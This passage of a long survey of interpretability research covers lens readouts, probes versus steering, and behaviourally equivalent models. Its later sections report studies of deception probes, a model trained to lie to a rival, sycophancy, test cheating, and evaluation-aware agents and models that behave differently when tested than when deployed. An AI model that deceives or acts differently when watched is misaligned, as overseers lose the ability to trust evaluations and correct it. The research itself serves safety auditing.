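*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found a related effect across token positions. The researchers built a viewer that shows lens readings for every layer and token and lets a user edit any of them. They studied prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The model answers "Austin", and "Texas" appears in the lens along the way.

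The J-lens ranked "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at that token in layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of prompts about US cities, such swaps produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The researchers also replaced the city token's entire vector with the one from a prompt about Oakland. This changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 onwards, because the model had already copied the necessary information to later tokens.

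The lens continued to show "Texas" at the city token after edits to that token had stopped changing the answer, and the word first ranked top there after that point, at layer 28. Someone looking for the clearest reading would therefore choose a layer where the word no longer affects the answer. The word might still affect a longer reply, since later tokens can attend back to the city, but the experiment measured only the next word.

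"Texas" was also the top word at layer 25 at the last token of the prompt. Replacing this token's whole vector changed the output, so by then the token carried the information that determined the answer. But swapping only the state there produced the new capital in at most 8% of the US pairs. In the Dallas example, the swap made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues describe the state at this position as readable but not used, but this example suggests that the state's vector did affect the output, as a possible answer and no longer as a step towards finding the capital.

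They also found that the two lenses give different directions for the same word, with different effects. The logit lens direction for "Tokyo" is the one the last layer uses to score the word. Adding such a direction to the last token made the model output the chosen capital in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layer 28. The J-lens direction worked better for changing the country that the model reasons from. Using it to swap one country for another at the country's own token gave the new capital in 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction at the same layer. The two directions have little in common in the middle of the network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8. So "the model's direction for Tokyo" is ambiguous unless we specify what the direction does.

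### Equal changes in the readout with unequal effects

Mazaheri tested whether the amount a word moves in the lens could serve as a rough measure of its importance, using the passages and letter tables described above. Suppose one prompt has a Japanese passage and a table that pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V. The researcher patches in a state from a donor prompt with a Swedish passage and a different table. If the model takes Swedish from the donor and looks it up in the original table, it will answer V. Copying the donor's answer would give a different letter, so this tests whether the model uses the new language.

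At layer 39, Mazaheri compared patches to the whole residual stream, the attention output, and the contribution of a single attention head. Each patch made the donor's language rise in the lens by a similar amount. On average, its rank number, counting from 1 at the top, fell by a factor of about 43 to 68. On Mazaheri's logarithmic scale, the three changes were within 12% of one another.

The patches' effects on the answer differed much more. Mazaheri measured how far each patch raised the score of the predicted letter relative to the incorrect alternatives. The increase was 2.56 for the residual stream and 0.44 and 0.35 for the other two components, so the largest was 7.4 times the smallest. Patching the residual stream changed the model's choice to the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs, while patching the attention output did so in one pair and patching the single head did so in none.

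The attention patch raised the predicted letter's score, but it would have seemed to have almost no effect if Mazaheri had recorded only the final choices. All three patches would have looked about equally important if the lens had been the only measurement. Within each set of trials, the change in the lens also correlated weakly with the change in the answer, at 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08.

A further test suggests why the residual stream had a larger effect. Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the donor's language from the patch and kept everything else. The model then chose the predicted letter 19–46% less often, depending on the layer and the pairing of prompts. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. So the readable direction contributes to the answer, but at least half the effect comes from something else in the residual stream, which Mazaheri did not identify.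 The three patches may have carried similar amounts of the readable direction and different amounts of this other information.

Mazaheri also found that a word can rank high in the lens without belonging to the J-space part of an activation. The rank came from comparing the activation with each word separately, while the J-space part is a combination of a few words chosen together to fit the activation. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.24, and the correct language had a coefficient of exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. The finding that the J-space part drives reports and two-hop answers therefore does not necessarily apply to every word that ranks high in the lens.

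The three-way comparison covers one layer of one model and one kind of task, so the 7.4-fold difference cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere. Still, a single case is enough to show that equal movements in the lens can accompany very different effects on the answer.

### Alternative explanations and imperfect vectors

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the work by Gurnee and colleagues. The result, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. The reviewer is less sure about the memory's detailed properties, and considers several other explanations for the swap results.

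One example concerns two-hop facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Alternatively, if the vector for "Paris" is close to the sum of a general French direction and a direction for capital cities, the model could identify both at once and add them. In the second case, swapping "France" for another country would still change the capital the model gives, even though "France" was never an intermediate step.

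Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this objection by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because it also changed the answer's direction, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which supports the view that Sonnet 4.5 reaches the answer in a sequence of steps.

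The reviewer and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate throughout their two-hop tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that the answers were linearly related to the intermediates. These results do not show that the intermediate word is a step in the computation, and a harder set of questions is still needed to test that.

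The replication used a lens built from 25 prompts, and its other results were mixed. The team reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and found a weak positive effect when they swapped the item the model was about to report. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of errors in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The reviewer also expects errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies whatever else the vector contains. Zahedi and colleagues found that J-lens vectors missed the relevant information on prompts asking for antonyms or French translations. J-lens swaps succeeded at most 7% of the time, while replacing the word's whole vector, which did contain that information, succeeded in 80–88% of cases.

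Words with many meanings caused the most problems, probably because averaging over contexts blurs their different uses. Zahedi and colleagues recommend checking whether a word appears in the lens at its own token before trying to swap it. If it does not, a failed swap is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they used one swap across many questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the expected answer. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while number-word swaps succeeded in none. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors. The experiment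 cannot distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether the lens shows the right thing.

The language experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the same vectors worked in two of its tasks. But it used one developer's closed model, so outside researchers cannot rerun it on that model. The independent studies, which used open models and different tasks, support the general point that a readable word can have different effects, but they did not reproduce all four of the original experiment's tasks.

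Ablation results are also harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. If researchers ablate the words associated with recognising a test, the model may behave differently because it no longer recognises the test, or because it is less likely to write those words, which would have influenced the rest of its response. The review raises this objection to an audit experiment described in a later section. The objection applies less to the language experiment, where many of the answers were a single word.

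The reviewer's team found a similar ambiguity in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry that could be mistaken for prose. They might represent a decision to work out the meaning or a state of confusion, or they might be a side effect of interpretation. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of health benefits. Ablating the tokens had little effect, and steering at any single position did not work. The team thinks the tokens probably have a causal role, but has not ruled out that the steering simply disrupted the model.

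## Probes that decode information the model does not act on

A J-lens vector on average has some effect on the model's output, but a probe's direction may have none. Researchers first worked on this problem in studies of grammar.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks, in which every word has a random label, to measure how much a probe can memorise. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

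A linear probe and a small neural network were about equally good at identifying parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On a control task, which gives each word a random label, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, objects that control tasks don't closely resemble language, because they give a word the same label everywhere, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

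Even a highly selective probe can decode information that no later layer uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses decodable information by removing it and measuring the change in behaviour. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

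Removing any large part of an activation can hurt the model's performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
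| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relationship, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information.

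The figures for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

The result for phrase boundaries also has a narrow scope. Elazar and colleagues removed this information just before the word-prediction step, and they suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. A property that is irrelevant in one setting can also have a small role in another. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

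### Splitting a truth probe into features

Elazar and colleagues removed all the information about a property that linear probes could decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* instead tests which parts of a single probe's direction affect the model's answers. In its experiments, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, using only "True" or "False". At layer 20, a truth probe scored a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

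They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. If f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The second used the sensitivity of the model's output margin (its score for "True" minus its score for "False") to a small change in each f_i. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. This is far more than chance would produce, but the probe's weights and the output's gradient still mostly pick out different features.

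They then ablated sets of features by subtracting f_i d_i from the residual stream. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout, so the changes were not garbled output. The probe's score, by contrast, shifted by 24% when the researchers ablated the probe-only features and by 5% when they ablated the shared ones.

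The gap was smaller when they chose the features using half of the statements and measured the effects on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Random features still changed only 1%, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the output.

Ablating the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a run on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model changed 86 of its 710 "True" answers to "False" (about 12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (about 4%). The raw counts exaggerate how one-sided the effect was, because the model originally answered "True" much more often. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

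In further tests, removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction as a whole does affect them. The researchers also selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's actual score. That contribution depends on both the feature's alignment with the probe's direction and how strongly the feature activates.

| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
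|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's actual score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest output gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features with the largest effect on the probe's score also had the largest effect on the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence against interpreting a probe from its weights alone than against the probe itself. The output's gradient alone was no better a guide.

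A probe's weights can also be arbitrary. The researchers trained another kind of truth probe with several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the most strongly regularised probe shared only about 4 of its 30 most important features with the unregularised one. An auditor's list of "the features the probe relies on" may therefore reflect the regularisation strength used in training.

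### The Minerva-7B test

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared a probe's direction with J-lens directions as ways of correcting a model's answers. They asked Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, questions that contained falsehoods, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. In 25 cases, the model accepted the falsehood even though the correct name was among the top ten words in the J-lens.

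Ablating the J-lens direction for the false name in layers 19–29 corrected 11 of the model's 25 answers and made 3 worse. Ablating a random direction corrected none. A linear probe trained on 640 other prompts to tell true premises from false ones reached 77% accuracy on facts outside its training data. Ablating the probe's direction also corrected none of the 25 answers, and it changed only three outputs.

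Davide and Collovà conclude that a linearly decodable concept need not control what the model says. Their result is consistent with this, but they did not test the probe well. It reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where they intervened. Earlier layers could already have used the information by that point.

There was also little reason to expect that ablating the probe's direction would make the model correct false premises. The probe detects whether a premise is false. If the model uses that information to reject false premises, removing it should make the model accept more of them. A better test would ablate the direction on prompts where the model had rejected the false premise, and check whether the model then accepted it.

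The J-lens direction had an advantage because it represented the name the model was about to output. On 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, ablating the correct name's direction removed the name from 99 answers. In one answer, the model then attributed the *Divine Comedy* to an Italian author "named Italian". Blocking the false name may have worked similarly, by letting the model output its next candidate.

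The same study compared how well two lenses worked for reading and for intervention. Among 29 wrong answers, the J-lens detected the correct name in 25 and the logit lens in 21. According to an automatic check, ablating the false name's direction restored the correct name in 13 cases with the J-lens and 12 with the logit lens. The samples are too small to establish that the J-lens reads better, and any advantage it had in reading did not produce a similar advantage in intervention.

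### Why a good probe can be poor for steering

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it, even when the model uses the concept. Suppose an activation has two components:

h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n/3

Here z is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is unrelated noise. The average activation with the concept minus the average without it is (1, 0). Researchers often steer along this difference, but a probe along it outputs z + n, so the noise obscures the concept.

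A probe with weights (1, −3) does much better, because h₁ − 3h₂ = z. Its largest weight is on h₂, which contains no information about the concept but lets the probe cancel the noise in h₁.

Suppose that later layers use only h₁. A steering step of length 1 along the mean difference raises h₁ by 1. A step of the same length along the probe's direction raises h₁ by 1/√10, or about 0.32, and mostly changes h₂. The perfect probe is therefore about a third as effective for steering. If later layers instead computed h₁ − 3h₂, the probe's direction would be more effective. The activations are identical in both cases, so one cannot tell from them which direction will work better.

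Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a set of directions that runs between the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction avoids noisy combinations of components, as the perfect probe does in the example above. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

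The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference towards the true answer only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. The best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

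The size of the penalty depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between them worked better than either. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

They also transferred directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this loss may come from the linear maps used for the transfer, and most comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Still, a probe that works in a new model is not good evidence that an intervention will work there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between models. In Qwen3 14B,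 a linear method often decoded relations between concepts reasonably well, but editing along the directions it found gave little control over the predicted words. In two Llama models, the same method did relatively well at both decoding and editing.

Directions can also affect a model's behavior without having a clear readout. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decoded them as an incoherent list of words. They probably encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. An auditor who intervenes only on directions with a clear readout would miss them.

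### Two kinds of agreement and one steering vector

Steering can also fail to use a distinction in the activations. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed with the user's opinion. Buchan tested both sides of each topic, and on seven topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took (93% of statements on average). It agreed with 96% of correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round.

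To reduce sycophancy, Buchan took the average activation before disagreement, subtracted the average before agreement, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it generated its answer. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with correct facts also fell, by 14%.

The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in different subspaces. The subspaces' similarity was about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. However, the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable.

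A classifier can give different outputs for two activations, whereas a fixed steering vector moves both by the same amount, so any difference in the effect must come from the later layers. Buchan's vector was also unlikely to separate the two kinds of agreement, because it was calculated from both kinds pooled. A vector based on the difference between them might work better, as might interventions on individual attention heads, which Buchan leaves open.

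The evidence that the model distinguishes sycophancy from factual agreement is uncertain. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, while the factual ones included vaccines and the moon landing. The two subspaces may therefore partly reflect the topic of the question, and random splits do not rule this out.

The vector's effect also depended on the prompt. At half the strength used in the main test, it lowered agreement with correct facts by 3% in the casual conversation. When the prompt did not ask the model to act as a friend, agreement fell from 100% to 70%. A steering vector's side effects under one prompt can therefore be much larger than those measured under another.

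### What a failed steering attempt leaves open

If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information. The probe may have found a direction that cancels noise, as in the two-component example, or the researcher may have intervened after the relevant computation, as may have happened with Minerva.

The tool used for the intervention can also miss the signal. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests its method on a probe that detects code written to cheat a test. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the margin by which the probe separated cheating from correct code. Ablating the 50 most relevant features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when the probe ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it ran on the actual activations. If the model's behaviour had also stayed the same, that would have revealed little about whether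 the model uses the signal, because most of the signal was still there.

Steering may be too weak even at the right location. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a site where an earlier intervention had confirmed a causal effect on behaviour. Adding linear directions there had a measurable effect that grew with their strength but was never large enough to produce the target behaviour.

In other cases, the signal overlaps with information that the model needs for something else. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could detect errors by medical language models, but steering did not correct them. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the directions mattered. But 88% of the signal was shared with the computation needed for the task, and the loss may have come from damage to that computation.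 Neither the steering result nor the erasure result shows whether the model used the concept itself.

Removing information gives stronger evidence of non-use than failing to steer with it. Amnesic probing alters the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover the property. If the output does not change, later layers probably did not need the property in that form, although they might still use a nonlinear version or a copy at another token position. A failed steering attempt only shows that one direction, at one strength and in certain layers, did not have the intended effect. An auditor cannot determine from that failure, or from the probe's accuracy, whether the model uses the information.

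Behaviour can show that a model uses information without showing that it uses the copy a probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model gave the rival the wrong value in every trial, yet a probe trained on both situations recovered the true value perfectly from the final layer. The model must have used the true value somewhere to give the opposite one every time. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a leftover copy that the model no longer needed. Ablating that copy in the final layer could leave every answer unchanged, even though the model had used the bit earlier.

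## Models that answer alike but compute differently

Whole models can have identical readouts when the readout is their behaviour. Two cases, from 2019 and 2023, show this in models much smaller than current ones.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, so sums wrap around after 58 as hours do after 12. The networks learned input vectors that place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs between circles.

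Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks then used one of two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. On a single circle, the scores for a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the same for every c, so it rarely affects which c scores highest, but it makes all the scores small when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network compensates by combining several circles.

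The study compared a network whose attention was held constant with one that learned its attention pattern:

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score that remains when a − b is fixed (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
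| Correct answers with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

An auditor who recorded only the answers would have found no difference between the Pizza and Clock networks. Recording the full output scores would have been enough to tell them apart, because the Pizza network's scores depend strongly on a − b. Intervening on the input vectors by removing circles made the networks' answers differ too. With a single circle left, the Pizza network was right only 32.8% of the time and always failed at certain values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza network's input vectors also contained three other circles that were easy to see but contributed little. With only those three, it was right 16.7% of the time.

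Researchers dispute whether these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks released by Zhong and colleagues and trained hundreds of new ones. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, groups of first-layer neurons arranged the inputs in nearly the same disc, the shape expected from adding two points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that both designs learn the same algorithm and that a true Clock does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences.

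The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the sensitivity and score measurements overlap between the two designs, so neither measurement always identifies a network's design. But the distributions differed clearly, especially for sensitivity. The two original networks also responded differently when they lost circles, regardless of whether their algorithms are classified as the same.

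Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make altered copies of each model by changing parts that do not affect the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own copies more than those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, the activations should not be consistently closer to either.

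One method for telling such models apart compares their activations, after using interventions to find which parts of a model can change without affecting the task. One test used 600 transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. All were more than 96% accurate, but between them they used six hand-built algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Another test used GPT-2 and Pythia models, which complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families do this with different circuits, meaning different sets of internal components. The average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

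Even one model may use more than one mechanism for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. In some pairs, including variants of the John and Mary task in all three models, the circuit found for one variant did not explain the model's behaviour on the other. A match between two models on one wording of a task may therefore not hold for another wording.

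### One hundred models from the same start

The modular addition networks gave the same answers on every possible input. Language models face an open-ended set of inputs, so a hidden difference can appear when the inputs change. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

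All 100 models had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, the standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which fails because "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

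| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best models did not handle the misleading cases well. The models differed only on some kinds of sentence. None scored above 4% on passives, where, for example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers.

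Pairs of these models disagreed on an average of 6.9% of individual MNLI examples, so the models were not strictly observationally equivalent, though their overall scores did not show this. An auditor who compared answers one by one would have seen that the models differed, but not that one of them would fail almost every time the subject and object were swapped.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a difference in the same models' weights. They mixed the weights of models A and B,

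θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measured the mixed model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary MNLI examples as α went from 0 to 1. Between two models that did well on the word-overlap cases, the loss stayed low. The same was true between two that did badly. Between a good and a bad model, it rose in the middle.

The models formed two clusters. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on those cases, even though the clustering used only MNLI data. Models in one cluster relied on which words the sentences shared. Models in the other used grammatical structure but also took shortcuts, such as predicting that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. The clusters also differed somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so the ordinary scores contained a faint sign of the split, but changing the weights made it much easier to see.

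### One answer through different internal states

In these comparisons, the models differ in many ways at once. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, isolates a single difference by giving one network the same prompt twice and changing one internal state in the second run. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15, and computes

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

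y = z₃ mod 8

where y is the answer. Belay built the network so that all information about a, b and c must pass through z₂, and the answer module receives only z₃.

Adding 8 to z₂ adds 40 to 5z₂, which is equivalent to adding 8 modulo 16. So z₃ also changes by 8, and the last step removes the difference. For the prompt (1, 1, 2, 1), the normal run has z₂ = 4 and z₃ = 5, and the answer is 5. Setting z₂ to 12 changes z₃ to 13, but the answer is still 5.

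This change is the only one of the 15 possible replacements for z₂ that leaves the answer the same. An auditor who tried only this one and looked only at the answer might wrongly conclude that the network does not use z₂. Setting z₂ to 5, for example, makes z₃ equal to 10 and the answer 2. An intervention can therefore leave the answer unchanged because of the value chosen, and measuring z₃ as well would have revealed the effect.

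Belay tested five small feed-forward networks and three transformers, and all responded to the interventions as the arithmetic predicts. The study then encoded evidence of the path in the generated text. Trusted software recorded the value of z₂ and slightly favoured a different pattern of interchangeable words in a fixed report for each value. A detector identified the correct value in both runs of all 128 prompts, in each of two evaluations per architecture.

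The experiment shows that a state can affect later computation without changing the answer, and that a designer can mark the output to indicate which state occurred. It does not show how to recover the path from ordinary text, because the detector finds a mark that the software added. The networks had 12,648 and 546,088 parameters, and their training included the correct values of z₂ and z₃. Belay did not test whether the mark survives editing or paraphrase.

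A further test suggests that such states may be hard to find when nobody has built them in. Belay trained transformers of similar size on the answers alone, and they learned the task perfectly. In one of them, linear probes at 20 locations identified z₂ with at most 23.8% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing and a preset requirement of 70%. That requirement was demanding because the answer depends only on z₂ modulo 8, so the network could solve the task without distinguishing 4 from 12. But the probes also did poorly on z₂ modulo 8, with at most 45.5% accuracy. The network may have represented this value nonlinearly or elsewhere, or may have computed the answer in another way.

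### What finite tests can identify

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the problem of matching behaviour to alignment tests in a formal argument. A hypothesis θ describes how a model would act in every possible situation. It defines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any other information available to the model, z. In this paper, a model is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on any information that correlates with being tested, such as the format of the prompt, even if the dependence is accidental and the model doesn't recognise the test.

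Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if they produce the same probability distribution over everything the tests record. A hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The main theorem assumes that:

- the tests cover a finite set of interactions
- the possible policies include ones that depend on z
- at least two hypotheses give the same policy on all the tested interactions but different policies elsewhere.

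The last assumption supplies a pair like the toy models P and Q, so no analysis of the test results can distinguish the two hypotheses. That would be true even without evaluation awareness. McCoy's models, for example, diverged on new sentences without any sign that they recognised a test. Evaluation awareness also means that more tests of the same kind may not help, because the model can detect what they have in common.

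Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. The deployment gap follows from rules written into the agents, so the experiment shows that such models are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

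The paper also reports a version of Llama-3.2-3B that output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. It always gave the correct label with the original wording, but when those statements were paraphrased, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and usually gave neither label. A language model can therefore have this kind of switch, but this one depended heavily on exact wording.

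A further result limits how much behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Suppose that the two are equally likely, and let I be the mutual information between the setting and everything the model observes, measured in natural units. I is zero if the observations give no clue about the setting. The probability of any action can then differ between the settings by at most

√(2I)

If I = 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points. Above I = 0.5, the limit exceeds 100 points and places no restriction on the gap. Making tests resemble deployment can thus narrow the gap, but the tests must resemble it in everything the model sees, including the requests.

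Santos-Grueiro proposes adding internal activations to the record. Auditors could then distinguish two models that give the same answers if the models' activations had different distributions on some of the tested interactions. The paper does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that behavioural tests are useless, but it does call access to activations necessary. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because tests on new inputs can also rule out hypotheses.

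Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that internal evidence does not guarantee an answer either. Two harmless models can have different activations simply because their training runs differed, so an auditor must also know which differences matter for safety. A tool built to detect one kind of internal state may also miss another. Haralambiev compared two models with near-identical behaviour and found that deception probes flagged one at least 95% of the time and missed the other almost entirely (*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, 2026).

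### When a hidden difference matters

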